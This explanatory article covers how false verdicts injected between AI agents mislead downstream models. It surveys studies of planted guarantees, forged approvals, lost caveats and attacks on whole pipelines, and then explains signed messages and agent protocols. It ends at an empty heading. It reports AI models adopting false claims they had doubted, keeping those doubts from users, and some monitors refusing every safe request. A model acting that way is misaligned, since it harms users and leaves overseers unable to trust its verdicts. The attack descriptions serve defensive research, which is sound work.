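# Defences against blind trust between AI agents: signing, channel separation and trained verification

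## What an injected verdict is and how it reaches a model

Defences against blind trust between AI agents are methods for stopping a language model from acting on a false conclusion from another AI system. A language model by itself only reads and writes text. Developers can give it tools such as web search or a code executor, memory that lasts between sessions, or sub-agents that do part of the work. A language model that uses any of these and reports a result is called an augmented agent. Many systems now join several agents into a pipeline, where one gathers information, another reviews it, and another carries out an action such as paying a refund or merging code into a product.

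The agent that sends a result is upstream, and the model that receives the result and acts on it is downstream. The result is often a verdict, meaning a conclusion presented as settled, such as "safe", "approved", "verified" or simply an answer. Verdicts save work because the downstream model can act on them without repeating every search and test, but this also gives attackers a way to mislead it. An injected verdict is a false verdict that an attacker has placed where the downstream model will read it.

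In *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026) built a small pipeline of four agents. A Supervisor hands a task to a Researcher, which retrieves documents and summarises them. A Validator reads the summary and approves or refuses the task, and an Executor makes the changes to an email database. The Validator receives no information about where the summary's contents came from.

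A verdict of this kind can influence a decision without giving any grounds for it. In their vocabulary for agent runs, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (*From Agent Traces to Trust*, 2026) record what influenced an outcome separately from the evidence that supports it, since a tool output can be one without being the other. The word "verified" in a message shows only that somebody wrote it, not that a test took place. *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation* (2026) therefore compares ten declarations by agents that their code was fixed against the code itself.

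### The missing length check

Suppose a C program copies each packet it receives from the network into a fixed-size block of memory without first checking that the packet's stated length fits. Anyone can then send an overlong packet that overwrites adjacent memory, a classic way to crash a program or take it over. An auditing agent examines the code and wrongly tells a reviewing model that the length check exists, citing a line number. The reviewing model, which has permission to merge code, accepts the report and approves the change.

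The example follows an experiment by Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*. They asked models to audit real C and C++ functions with known vulnerabilities and supplied notes from a static analyser, a program that examines code without running it. In one condition, they replaced the true notes with fabricated guarantees that a missing check was present. Each guarantee cited a line, and in one case that line only returned an error code. The models had the whole function and could have checked the cited lines, but the false guarantees lowered detection of real vulnerabilities by up to 19 percentage points compared with true notes about the same operations. For some models, detection hardly changed.

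Liu and Gao also tried the opposite lie, telling the models that a check was missing from code that contained it. One model, deepseek-chat, disputed these false alarms in 80% of its answers but disputed the false guarantees in only 28%. A false guarantee is also the more useful lie for an attacker who wants bad code merged. Liu and Gao's explanation is that an alarm sends the model to the cited line to look for the check, whereas a guarantee gives it a reason to stop looking there and look elsewhere. They note that the study does not demonstrate this mechanism directly. Part of the gap may come from the task, because finding a check that exists is easier than establishing that none does. Another model, qwen-plus, disputed guarantees more often than alarms.

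### Why resistance to injected instructions does not help

Most work on attacks against agents concerns prompt injection, in which an attacker hides a command in a web page, email or document that the agent will read. In the example, the attacker would add a comment to the code ordering the reviewer to approve it. With an injected verdict, the attacker instead states that the length check exists and leaves the reviewer to conclude that the code should be approved.

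Schlichtkrull (2025), in *Attacks by Content*, illustrates the difference with two airline-ticket sellers. One uses its page to tell shopping agents to ignore cheaper competitors. The other falsely promises to refund 90% of the price after purchase. Only the first page contains a hidden command that a filter could find. The second reads like any other offer, and if it were true, the agent would be right to take it.

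Defences against prompt injection rest on a separation between instructions, which the model should take only from its user, and data, which it should read without obeying. An injected verdict stays on the data side of that line. A reviewer that reads the audit report as data, exactly as its designers intended, will use the report to decide, and the false statement does its work there. Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, call this judgement manipulation and keep it apart from attribution confusion, where the agent mistakes data for a command. They write the property that a secure agent should have as

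J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d)

Here q is the user's request, d is the material the agent must read, J is the decision it reaches, and δ is text that the attacker adds to d without changing the correct answer. In the example, d is the code and δ is the false report. The report does not add a length check to the program, so the right decision is still to reject, and a reviewer with the property would reject with or without the report. Qu and colleagues find that even CaMeL does not enforce this property. CaMeL derives the agent's tool calls from the user's request alone so that outside text cannot redirect them, but a reviewer can reach a wrong conclusion without making any unauthorised call.

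The condition is easier to meet for code than for approvals. A reviewer can open the file and see whether line 12 tests the length. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) gives the example of an email that requests a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. The agent can't tell from the wording whether the approval took place. If it ignores all such claims, it will disregard real approvals, and if it accepts them all, it will act on false ones. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue informally that no fixed rule avoids this trade-off when the agent has no independent way to check.

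They also tested existing defences on 4,200 pairs of emails. The emails in each pair differed in one clause. One version falsely asserted that the recipient's email assistant already had authority to reply, and the other merely remarked that an automated reply would be fine. Two widely used injection detectors scored between 0.43 and 0.59 at distinguishing the versions, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. When the user had asked only for a summary, a Llama model trained to resist injected instructions sent an unauthorised reply to 88.2% of the emails with the false claim and 85.1% of the neutral ones, so the false claim added only about three percentage points. The same model without the training replied to 54.0% of the emails with the false claim. These results suggest that the training did not teach the model to respect the limits of its user's request, but they are weak evidence about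 credulity towards false authority in particular.

Direct comparisons of claims and commands support this. *Voluntary Servitude* (Zendel, Levy and colleagues, 2026) found that planted claims containing no command steered agents about as often as injected commands did (60.4% against 66.0%). *SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)* (2026) attacked product recommenders through web pages, with claims and commands placed in the same position on the page. With Anthropic's Sonnet model, claims scored 0.917 for successful manipulation and commands scored 0.042, though the number of trials was small. A plausible explanation is that developers have trained newer models hard against commands in retrieved text and much less against false statements.

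### Three causes of a false verdict

The reviewer in the example reads one claim, that the length check exists. The claim can be false for three reasons, and a defence that removes one can leave the others in place.

A **forged message** carries a verdict that the auditing agent did not issue. The agent may never have run, or it may have correctly reported that the check was missing, and an attacker altered the report before the reviewer read it. The attacker must be able to write to whatever lies between the two agents, such as a shared memory, a message queue or a file. In one attack that Safin and colleagues staged, a malicious routine replaced the Validator and recorded an approval without any model having looked at the task.

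Sometimes the attacker needs far less. If the reviewer identifies senders only by what the text asserts, any field that it reads will do. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Follow-Up Effect*, gave models requests such as insurance claims that the written criteria clearly ruled out, and put into the customer's own note a message purporting to come from a supervisor who had already approved the case. The prompt labelled the note as the customer's unverified words. One model, Seed-2.0-Mini with its reasoning mode on, approved 42.1% of these requests, while GPT-6.1-Sol approved none. (GPT-6.1-Sol had also helped to select the test cases, which may flatter its score.)

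**Corrupted sender.** The auditing agent wrote that the check exists, and the message arrived unaltered, but the agent was wrong because somebody had fooled it or taken it over. The attacker must control something the auditor reads or runs, such as a comment in the code, the description attached to the proposed change, a retrieved document or the output of a tool. The person who submits the vulnerable code usually controls the first two, so this attack may require no break-in. Liu and Gao describe work by Alexopoulos and colleagues in which crafted descriptions, refined over several attempts, hid 32 of 33 real vulnerabilities from automated reviewers. They also cite a test by Thornton on 100 samples in which misleading code comments had no significant effect on frontier models, so success depends a good deal on the model and the attacker's persistence.

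The false claim may originate several steps earlier in the chain. *Audit Without Verification* (2026) reports that auditing models raised almost no allegations themselves. In chains of Claude models, the auditor named a culprit in 62.6% of episodes where nothing was wrong but an earlier agent had raised a false alarm, and in only 40.4% of episodes with a genuine defect. These errors were on the side of caution, whereas the false length check favours approval. In both cases, the auditor's signature on the verdict would be genuine but would be little evidence that an audit had taken place.

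Forged messages and corrupted senders are modern forms of the confused deputy problem, which Norm Hardy described in 1988. In this problem, a component with few privileges causes one with more privileges to misuse its legitimate authority. The attacker in the example cannot merge code, but can cause the reviewer to merge the vulnerable program. Because this merge is within the reviewer's permissions, a system that checks only those permissions will let the change through.

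A lost caveat can produce an injected verdict without an attacker. For example, the auditing agent reports that, according to the developer's notes, the length check exists, and adds that it has not verified this. A summariser then shortens the report and tells the reviewer only that the length check exists.

Hu (2026) traced this process in *Silence Is Endorsement*, using claims that an action was authorised, each with a warning that it was unverified. Five summarising models dropped the warning in 10 to 13% of their outputs. Models that compressed the claims into short memory notes lost the warning's meaning in 36 to 90% of cases, depending on the model. A monitor built on Llama-3.1-8B approved 5% of risky actions when the warning was in place and 60% when only the claim remained.

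Monitors can approve risky actions even when a summary keeps the warning. When Hu used a better summariser, the wording of the warning survived 98% of the time, but two monitors still approved 43% and 48% of the risky actions. The summaries had made the authorisation the main statement and moved the warning to the end, where it no longer clearly applied to the claim. An attacker could exploit summarisation without forging anything, by submitting a claim honestly labelled "unverified" and waiting for routine compression to remove the label.

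### Measuring the damage

*Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) provides two of the basic measures. One is the adoption rate, the share of runs in which false content appears in the final answer, counting only runs in which that content reached the model. In one test, an agent had to summarise three documents with the help of a sub-agent, which returned five sentences on each document and no source text. The researchers replaced one main claim in a summary with a false one, so that a paper famous for introducing a design based on attention appeared to use a different technique, convolution. The adoption rate in this test averaged 40.1% across 14 models.

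A sub-agent is meant to supply what the model does not know, so a high adoption rate alone does not show misplaced trust. Yang and colleagues therefore compute an override rate, which is the adoption rate on items the model already knows. They count an item as known if the model answers it correctly in at least two of three unaided attempts.

The unsafe action rate measures how often an action goes ahead when the task should have been blocked. A false rejection occurs when the defence blocks a correct verdict or a legitimate task. Safin and colleagues use both measures, and separately count how often an attack bypasses the Validator's judgement, whether or not an action follows.

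Suppose the reviewer in the example receives 100 code changes, 50 vulnerable and 50 sound. An attacker plants the false length-check report on all 50 vulnerable changes, and it reaches the reviewer in 40 cases. The reviewer repeats the claim in 24 of those. Without the report, it would have judged 25 of the 40 correctly, including 10 of the 24. A final test outside the model blocks four of the 24 changes, and the system merges the other 20. It blocks the remaining 26 vulnerable changes and five sound ones.

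| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption rate | 24 of the 40 runs that the false report reached | 60% |
| Override rate | 10 of the 25 changes that the reviewer judges correctly alone | 40% |
| Unsafe action rate | 20 of the 50 vulnerable changes | 40% |
| False rejection rate | 5 of the 50 sound changes | 10% |

If a program that rejects everything replaced the reviewer, it would adopt no false claims and merge no vulnerable code, so the adoption, override and unsafe action rates would all fall to zero. Only the false rejection rate, which would be 100%, would show that the system does no useful work.

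Real models come close to this, so a low unsafe action rate means little without the false rejection rate. With the warnings intact, one of Hu's monitors, Qwen2.5-14B, approved no risky actions but also refused every safe request. When Safin and colleagues planted a false approval in a retrieved document, their undefended pipeline carried out no unsafe action, but the Validator blocked 59.3% of the legitimate tasks, apparently because the planted text was so conspicuous. Similarly, in Liu and Gao's code auditing tests, false guarantees barely affected the accuracy of qwen-plus on the main set of functions, but the model also rejected more than two thirds of the correctly patched functions.

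## How often models adopt false verdicts when nothing protects them

Yang and colleagues ran the widest test of how readily models accept false results. They gave 14 models three kinds of tool and corrupted what the tools returned. The tools were the sub-agent described above, web search for answering 418 factual questions, and code execution for solving 300 arithmetic problems. For each search question, they chose a false answer that had once been true or was easy to confuse with the right one, such as a former German chancellor in place of the current one. A separate model then rewrote the search results to remove the correct answer and make the surrounding text fit the false one. For the arithmetic, a script multiplied or divided every number in the program's output by a factor between 1.01 and 2, and reversed the sign in half of the problems.

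They also ran smaller versions of each test on harder tasks. The table gives averages across models.

| Task and tool | Models | Correct without the tool | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions, web search | 14 | 54.7% | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Document summaries, sub-agent | 14 | 28.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Arithmetic, code executor | 14 | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% |
| Multi-step questions, web search | 3 | 49.4% | 58.9% | 47.3% |
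| Questions on long documents, sub-agent | 7 | 40.3% | 94.7% | 91.9% |
| Mathematical word problems, code executor | 7 | 72.3% | 21.5% | 21.4% |

The override rates show that models gave up answers they could produce themselves. All 14 models knew without help that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several changed their answer to Albert II, a monkey, after reading the corrupted search results. Four GPT models solved 85 to 94% of the arithmetic problems on their own, but reported the false output on 49 to 60% of the problems they could solve. A model that resisted false output from one tool did not necessarily resist it from another. Muse Glimmer adopted 4.9% of the false code outputs but 67.7% of the false search answers.

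The highest figure, 94.7%, comes from a test in which a sub-agent read a long document and returned a report of eight to ten sentences. The researchers changed one decisive sentence so that it supported a wrong option in a multiple-choice question. With an accurate report the models scored 99.2%, so they relied on the report almost completely in both cases. The override rate of 91.9% may include items the models didn't know, because a model guessing at random among four options would pass the test for "known" items, at least two correct answers in three attempts, about 16% of the time. In the summarising task, a model could leave out the false claim by chance without doubting it, which may explain part of the gap between 40.1% and 94.7%.

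Models were less likely to adopt an error when it was obvious. Adoption fell to 12.6% when the false search answer belonged to a different question, as when the results named "11" as the German chancellor. Models adopted false arithmetic results 56.3% of the time when the sign was right and 14.7% of the time when it was wrong. Familiarity also helped. False claims about papers published before the models' training ended remained in 24.0% of summaries, compared with 55.4% for papers published afterwards.

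False results also sharply reduced accuracy when a task needed two tools. Yang and colleagues gave six models 54 problems that required finding a literary fact, looking up a number for it in a table and calculating with that number. Accuracy was about 98% when the tools returned correct results. When both returned false results, it fell to 26.2% with a sub-agent and a code executor, and to 19.8% with search and a code executor.

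A smaller search test covered four of the most capable commercial models: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6. They adopted between 48.9% and 59.3% of the false answers, with override rates of 33.3% to 40.0%. Each model attempted 90 questions once, so each figure is uncertain by ten points or more either way. The test shows that the problem extends beyond small models, but it is too small to rank these four.

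### Noticing the conflict and passing it on

Models often detected a problem before they repeated the false result. Yang and colleagues had another model read the reasoning in runs where the tested model gave the false result as its final answer. Two Qwen models with fully visible reasoning mentioned a conflict in 88% and 96% of the arithmetic runs, and wrote down the correct value in 73% and 64%.

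There is less evidence for other models. GPT and Gemini models expose only summaries of their reasoning. For two small GPT models, 4 to 15% of the available summaries mentioned a conflict. For one Gemini model, 63% of the search summaries did, but only 43 of its 519 runs had a readable summary. These counts also included remarks about rounding or formatting, so the counts of correct values are better evidence that a model had found the answer.

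Hardly any of this doubt reached the user. Across the search and code tests, 4.2% of the answers containing a false value included a warning. Muse Glimmer wrote two thirds of those warnings, and excluding that model, the rate was 1.5%. In a pipeline, the next agent usually receives the answer without the reasoning, so it doesn't see doubts that appear only in the reasoning.

*Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) found similar behaviour in models that judge other agents' work. The judges could run code, query databases and inspect files before deciding whether an agent had completed its task. The researchers added one false note, attributed to an expert who had supposedly already reviewed the work. Across four judges and five sets of tasks, the note overturned up to 40% of the verdicts that the judge got right without it. In one case the judge confirmed that all 200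 rows of a database had moved to their new location, but still failed the agent. Even a hesitant remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the work overturned about one correct verdict in ten.

To find out how the judges went wrong, Brown and colleagues used another model to compare each judge's work with and without the note. In 67% of the harmful reversals by Claude Sonnet and 75% of those by Claude Opus, the judge investigated, reached the right conclusion in its own words and then deferred to the note. More tools or time would do little to help in these cases, because the judge had already found the right answer. The other judges more often invented support for the note or stopped at the first evidence that agreed with it.

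In *Beyond Belief* (2026), five models rated the credibility of a set of false notices, then received a user's request and the tools to act on it. Models carried out harmful actions based on notices they had rated as untrustworthy. Their behaviour seemed to depend more on whether an action looked risky in itself, as a request for a payment or a password does, than on whether they believed the notice. Such caution would offer little protection against an injected verdict about something routine, such as a changed delivery address.

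### False guarantees and false alarms

The code-auditing experiment by Liu and Gao is closer to the case of the missing length check, since the auditor can see the evidence. The full study covered 11 model configurations from four vendors and 916 pairs of C and C++ functions, each pair a vulnerable version and its repair. On 83 vulnerable functions, deepseek-chat detected 75% of the flaws when given true notes about the relevant operations and 64% when given false guarantees. With the false guarantees, it missed ten flaws it had detected with the true notes and detected one it had missed. Detection rates for four of seven other models fell by 13 to 19 percentage points.

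False alarms had the opposite effect. When the notes on repaired functions included a false claim that the new check was missing, deepseek-chat judged 79% of the functions correctly, up from 67% with true notes. The false claim directed the model to the right operation, where it found the check. False alarms did not significantly lower accuracy in any of the 11 configurations.

Accuracy is a poor measure of deference. If a reviewer rejects everything, false guarantees appear harmless and false alarms cannot make it more suspicious. The model qwen-plus came close to rejecting everything. It called 77% of functions vulnerable even with true notes, and false guarantees barely changed its detection rate on the first set of functions (88% to 87%). On a later, unseen set, they lowered its detection rate from 89% to 78%.

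Liu and Gao therefore measured how far each kind of false note moved verdicts towards its own claim, compared with true notes about the same operations:

guarantee shift = P(safe | false guarantee) − P(safe | true notes)

alarm shift = P(vulnerable | false alarm) − P(vulnerable | true notes)

asymmetry = guarantee shift − alarm shift

P is the share of functions that receive the verdict. The guarantee shift uses only vulnerable functions and the alarm shift only repaired ones, so a positive shift always means that the false note made more verdicts wrong. For deepseek-chat, the share of vulnerable functions called safe rose from 25% to 36%, a shift of +0.11. The share of repaired functions called vulnerable fell from 33% to 21%, a shift of −0.12. Assuming every answer contained a verdict, the asymmetry is about +0.23. If false notes only made the model more or less willing to raise an alarm,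 the two shifts would be about equal and the asymmetry would be near zero.

Liu and Gao devised the measure on four configurations, then wrote down their prediction and tested it on seven new models. The asymmetry averaged +0.16 (95% confidence interval +0.10 to +0.24) and was positive for six of the seven. The exception, kimi-k2.6, called 79% of functions vulnerable under true notes and hardly responded to either kind of false note. The measure therefore reduces the problem with accuracy but does not remove it, because a model that always gives the same verdict scores zero however little it has checked.

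The models could have caught most of the false guarantees. When the researchers asked deepseek-chat only to check the claims, it refuted 76% of the false guarantees and 79% of the false alarms, but it rarely checked them during an ordinary audit.

Brown and colleagues found the opposite pattern on four of their five sets of tasks, where a false note that the agent had failed overturned more correct verdicts than a false note that it had succeeded. The difference may be due to how specific the false alarms were. An alarm in the code audits named a particular operation, and checking that operation was enough to settle whether the alarm was right. The note to the judges claimed that some requirement was unmet without identifying it, and a long piece of work usually contains something to criticise. The exception was SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of real software repairs in which the agent's work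 included passing tests. There false approvals did more harm, as in the code audits. This weakness matters in software because an attacker who wants bad code merged needs a false approval.

### Whether stronger models defer more

In *When the Tool Decides*, Wang and Vemuri (2026) concluded that stronger models defer more. They asked Qwen2.5 agents to identify the subject of research papers and gave them a graph neural network that classified the papers partly by their citation links. The agent agreed with the network 60% of the time at 1.5 billion parameters, 97% at 3 billion and 98% at 7 billion. The agents could also request a score warning of likely mistakes, but in 83% of cases the largest agent asked only for the predicted subject.

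This deference made the network less accurate. For papers that mostly cite, or are cited by, papers on the same subject, it was right 71% of the time. An agent of the same size that instead looked up the neighbouring papers' subjects was right 81% of the time, and choosing the best available answer for each paper would have raised accuracy to 93%.

Copying the network was still more accurate than answering without it. With no tool, the largest agent was right on 16 to 42% of papers, depending on the group, while the network was right on 30 to 71%. The 1.5-billion-parameter agent departed from the network more often and lost 12 to 28 points of accuracy by doing so, so its lower agreement looks more like error than good judgement about when to disagree. Two other models of about 7 billion parameters, Mistral and OLMo, agreed with the network only 53% and 60% of the time, so the near-total copying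 may be partly a trait of the Qwen family. The prompt had also told every agent to consult its tools before answering.

In most of the tests by Yang and colleagues, by contrast, larger models adopted fewer false claims than smaller ones. The larger Gemma model adopted 22.5% of the sub-agent's false claims and the smaller one 61.4%. With reasoning off, the larger Qwen model also adopted fewer falsehoods than the smaller one with all three tools. However, with reasoning on, the larger Qwen model did slightly worse with the sub-agent (35.5% against 32.5%), and the larger of two open GPT models did slightly worse with the code executor. Yang and colleagues counted only false returns, while Wang and Vemuri measured agreement with a tool whether it was right or wrong, and a capable model should often agree with a tool that has more information than it does.

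Extra reasoning helps, particularly when the model can work out the answer itself. Turning on reasoning mode cut the larger Qwen model's adoption of false code outputs from 37.9% to 19.2%, and of false search answers from 75.7% to 57.7%. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) studied pressure from users who insisted on a wrong answer to a puzzle. Models gave in during 3.5% of conversations about puzzles they could reliably solve and 35.5% of those about puzzles they could not. At the highest reasoning setting, two models adopted no wrong answers in 548 and 648 conversations respectively. More reasoning would not help a model determine whether a department head approved a refund yesterday, because that question, unlike a puzzle, can't be answered from the information it contains.

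Reasoning can also make a model look more independent than it is. In the code audits, before it saw any notes, the DeepSeek model labelled 36% of functions vulnerable with reasoning off and 69% with it on. With reasoning on, it did not detect fewer flaws when given false guarantees, but it disputed only 14% of the guarantees. It was flagging more code in general, and without notes it cleared only 36% of the repaired functions.

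Among the judges that Brown and colleagues tested, capability did not predict susceptibility to false verdicts. The two Claude judges changed correct verdicts more often in longer investigations, while the two open-weight judges did so less often. These correlations were weak (between −0.27 and +0.23), and harder cases may both take longer and be easier to overturn.

Strong models can reason well about trust when given the relevant facts. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) told seven models how reliable a partner was and how much each check and a mistake would cost. GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at all three steps in 96.9% of 324 scenarios. The other six tended to check too much. Claude Sonnet 5 chose to check in 29 of 32 scenarios where checking was not worth the cost. A model reading an ordinary tool result does not have these figures, and often is not offered checking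 as an option. The excessive trust in the other studies may come less from a general reluctance to verify than from tasks that do not prompt the model to consider checking.

### Whether a tool result carries more authority than plain text

Bronder (2026), in *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, tested whether Claude Opus 5 trusts tool results simply because they come from tools. If models did this, developers could reduce the danger by delivering the same content in another form. The model had to report the colour code assigned to an item or decline to answer, and the only code available to it was false.

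When the code came in a tool result, the model adopted it in 14 of 24 trials, and in 7 of 24 when Bronder repeated the test four days later. When an earlier message from the assistant stated the code instead, the model never adopted it, even in the 12 trials where the code was correct. The model therefore seems not to have based its answers on the assistant's statement at all, which makes the comparison weaker evidence for the authority of tools than it first appears.

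In a fairer comparison, the user announced two records in advance, one in a tool result and one in ordinary text, and told the model to inspect both. The model adopted the false code in 57 of 60 trials when it was in the tool result and in all 60 when it was in the plain text, seemingly because the task presented the record as something to use. In the earlier test, labelling the tool result as unchecked had not helped (15 of 24). The model had no evidence against the code, so these trials are weak evidence of whether it would abandon something it already knew. In a separate run with a free and reliable way to check the code, the model checked every time and adopted none of 96 false codes.

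Yang and colleagues compared how often six models adopted false answers from a tool and from the user, and found similar rates for two tools but very different rates for the third. The models adopted false search answers in 75.4% of runs when they came from the tool and 77.4% when they came from the user. For sub-agent summaries, the figures were 39.0% and 36.7%. For arithmetic, they were 40.2% with the code executor and only 1.8% when the user stated the same number. The prompt for the executor runs told the models to use the tool, and a model that has handed over a calculation may not repeat it. When the user states the number, the model still has to do the calculation. The gap may therefore reflect who did the calculation as well as where the number came from.

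The claimed author matters too. In tests with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Brown and colleagues found that a false note had the most influence when they attributed it to a domain expert and the least when they attributed it to another AI judge, though it still moved verdicts substantially in that case. A note in the system prompt, where developers put their standing instructions, had about twice the effect of one in the middle of the record under review. *The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues, 2025), which tested commands rather than verdicts, reports that all 18 models obeyed a malicious request from a fellow agent, including models that had refused it from other sources. These results don't support a fixed ranking in which tools outrank text, because the influence of a false claim varies with its position, its supposed author and the model's task.

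### Attacks on whole pipelines

When a false verdict deceives one model, a later agent may still catch it. In *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) tested how much later agents help, using a pipeline of ten agents that included a planner, two researchers, a reviewer, a critic and a final validator. They ran 1,080 attacks, with the agents running on GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2.5 in turn.

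| What the attacker plants | What counted as success | Success rate across the three models |
|---|---|---|
| Commands, false citations and false completion notices in a retrieved page | The content passes through at least two agents without a warning | 61–72% |
| False plans and forged verdicts from the reviewer and critic | The coordinating agent commits to the result without verifying it | 79–83% |
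| False signals from the planner that the work is finished | The agents follow less than half of the plan | 81–86% |
| Results from impostors that take the place of real agents | Later agents accept the results and pass them on | 76–78% |

Even with reviewing agents, the pipeline recovered from at most 22% of successful attacks, and from fewer than 10% of those that used a retrieved page or a false completion signal. The retrieved page had the lowest success rate of the four attacks, although Bappy and colleagues call it the most effective. It did cause the largest fall in the accuracy of the final answers.

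They conclude that a pipeline's structure, not its model, determines whether an attack succeeds. The three models did differ by no more than 11 points within each attack, but the larger differences between attacks are harder to interpret because each attack had its own definition of success. Their supporting formula has no term for the model, but that is because it defines success as the absence of a check between agents, which leaves out the possibility that a model will read a false claim and reject it.

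In Safin and colleagues' pipeline, a false approval in a retrieved document never led the Validator to approve an unsafe task. When a malicious routine replaced the Validator and forged its approval, all the unsafe tasks went ahead, because no model had a chance to reject them. The two results show that the effect of a false verdict depends heavily on where it enters. A more sceptical model can help against a corrupted sender, though it cannot stop a forged message that bypasses it. Both results come from a pipeline that ran on a single model, Gemma 4 31B.

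### Honest error and deliberate attack

Most of the adoption rates in this section come from simulated mistakes, not falsehoods chosen by an attacker. Real pipelines also fail in these ways by accident. Human annotators had marked 836 errors in 147 recorded runs of agents on ordinary tasks. Bappy and colleagues judged that 452 of these errors, spread over 108 runs, were of kinds that an attacker could provoke. In one run, an agent credited its search agent with a finding although no search had taken place. In another, the coordinating agent planned four searches but did none of them and answered from memory.

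The same adoption rate leads to very different failure rates for honest errors and deliberate attacks. Suppose a search tool gives a false answer to 1% of questions and the model adopts 68% of the false answers it receives. Honest errors would then make about 0.7% of the model's answers wrong. An attacker who controls the tool's answer to one question can make it false every time, and would succeed on that question about 68% of the time.

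Attackers can also choose falsehoods that are likely to work. The sign was wrong in half of the false arithmetic problems, and models often caught this, which lowered the average rate to 35.5%. An attacker would keep the right sign, and the rate for problems with the right sign was 56.3%. Liu and Gao used only false guarantees that a careful reader of the function could refute, and they suggest that harder-to-refute guarantees could mislead models more.

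The search test put the false answer into the relevant results and removed the true one, which most real attacks would not do. An attacker who controls a single web page can't remove the true answer from other pages, where the model may find it. The 68.0% adoption rate therefore fits an attacker who controls the search tool or everything it retrieves, and probably overstates how often models would adopt a false answer from one planted page.

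## Signing messages to prove who sent them

A digital signature would let the Executor in Safin and colleagues' pipeline check whether an approval came from the Validator. To sign a message, a program combines it with a secret key to produce a short string, the signature, which it sends with the message. An attacker who alters the message or writes a new one can't produce a matching signature without the key.

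### Signing and checking a message

Suppose the auditing agent correctly reports that a code change is missing its length check, and an attacker between the agents wants the reviewer to believe the check is there. Before signing the report, code on the auditor's side puts it into canonical form, one agreed way of writing the data. Two programs can write the same data with different field order or spacing. A signature depends on every byte, so without this step, harmless reformatting in transit would invalidate it. For JSON, a common text format for structured messages, a published standard fixes the order of the fields and removes optional spaces.

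The code also adds a task identifier and a nonce, which is a number it never reuses. Without these, an attacker could take a genuine report that an earlier change was safe and resend it with the vulnerable change. The report should also contain a hash of the code that the agent audited. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes whenever the content does, so nobody could swap the code after the audit without being detected.

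Next, the code signs the report. The key stays in ordinary program code and never enters a prompt, because an attacker might trick a model that had read the key into revealing it. When the report arrives, code on the reviewer's side puts it into canonical form again and checks the signature, the task and the nonce. If m is the message that the auditor's code signed, m′ is the message that arrived and σ is the signature, then

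σ = Sign(private key, canon(m))

and the reviewer's code accepts the report only if

Verify(public key, canon(m′), σ) = 1

where canon puts a message into canonical form. Changing "missing" to "present" changes canon(m′), so the check fails and the reviewing model never reads the altered report.

A signature stays with the message, and anyone with the right key can check it later. Encrypting the connection between the agents would not have the same effect. As Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Signed but Not Safe*, the usual encryption for internet traffic ends at each machine along the route, so a relay, message queue or log in the middle has the plain text and can change it.

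### Shared keys and public keys

The simplest method is HMAC, in which the sender and receiver share one secret key. The sender computes a code from the message and the key, and the receiver repeats the calculation and compares the results. Because both use the same key, anyone who can check a message can also forge one. If every agent in a pipeline held the same key, an attacker who took over the summariser could send approvals in the auditor's name.

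Public-key signatures such as Ed25519 avoid this by giving each agent two keys. The private key makes signatures and the public key can only check them, so the auditor can give its public key to every other agent without letting any of them impersonate it. The receiver must already have the auditor's public key from a source that the attacker can't change.

Chen and colleagues ran their experiments with a single HMAC key held by the surrounding code. They then re-signed the stored messages with Ed25519 and repeated all 832 checks. Every outcome was the same, including the rejection of all 171 messages that their simulated attacker had altered. They also made 600 signatures with the wrong agent's key, and all of them failed verification. If all the agents had shared one key, the checks could not have distinguished one agent from another.

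### What agents sign today

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets agents from different organisations find each other and delegate tasks. Google launched it in April 2025, and the Agentic AI Foundation reports that the first stable version appeared in March 2026 with signed agent cards. An agent card describes an agent, including its skills and the address where others should send it work. Without a signature, an attacker could copy a trusted agent's card and change only the address.

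In the version 1 schema in Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, the card has a field for signatures, but messages, their parts and the artifacts that contain a task's results do not. Each message must identify its sender, but the sender field records only whether the message came from the client or the server. In the length-check example, the reviewer could use a signed card to find the auditor, but nothing in the standard format would protect the audit report.

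A valid signature on a card does not prove that the card's owner is trustworthy. Ghumare (2026) explains in *A2A v1.0* that the signature can specify where the verifier fetches the public key. An attacker could therefore publish their own card and sign it correctly. Ghumare advises developers to check the signature and then decide separately whether to delegate work to the organisation behind the key.

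Developers can add signatures to A2A messages themselves, since the schema leaves room for metadata and extensions. *Confidential Agent Messaging*, an IETF draft from August 2026, proposes a signed envelope that states a message's purpose and when it expires. Version 1 of the A2A schema has no equivalent.

Payments have stronger protection. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a merchant signs the exact contents of a checkout, and the user approves it on a screen that no language model controls. The approval produces two signed mandates, one for the purchase and one for the payment, and a hash ties both to that checkout. If the user will be absent, they sign a set of limits in advance, together with the shopping agent's public key. The agent can then sign a purchase, and ordinary code at the merchant and the payment companies checks that the purchase falls within the limits.

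AP2 does not allow Ed25519 for the merchant's signature on the checkout. Ed25519 always gives the same signature for the same message, which could let someone identify a purchase by looking up its hash in a table of likely purchases. AP2 works with the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a standard for online shopping by agents. UCP's *ap2 mandates* requires canonical form for mandates, which pass through several parties, but not for ordinary requests that the receiver checks immediately over the same connection.

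A mandate shows that the user authorised a purchase, but it does not cover the claims that led the agent to choose that purchase. The ticket seller who falsely promises a 90% refund could still obtain a correctly signed payment. Chen and colleagues cite work by Louck and colleagues in which text in product descriptions steered shopping agents into validly signed purchases that the user had not intended.

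### A test of signed messages in a pipeline

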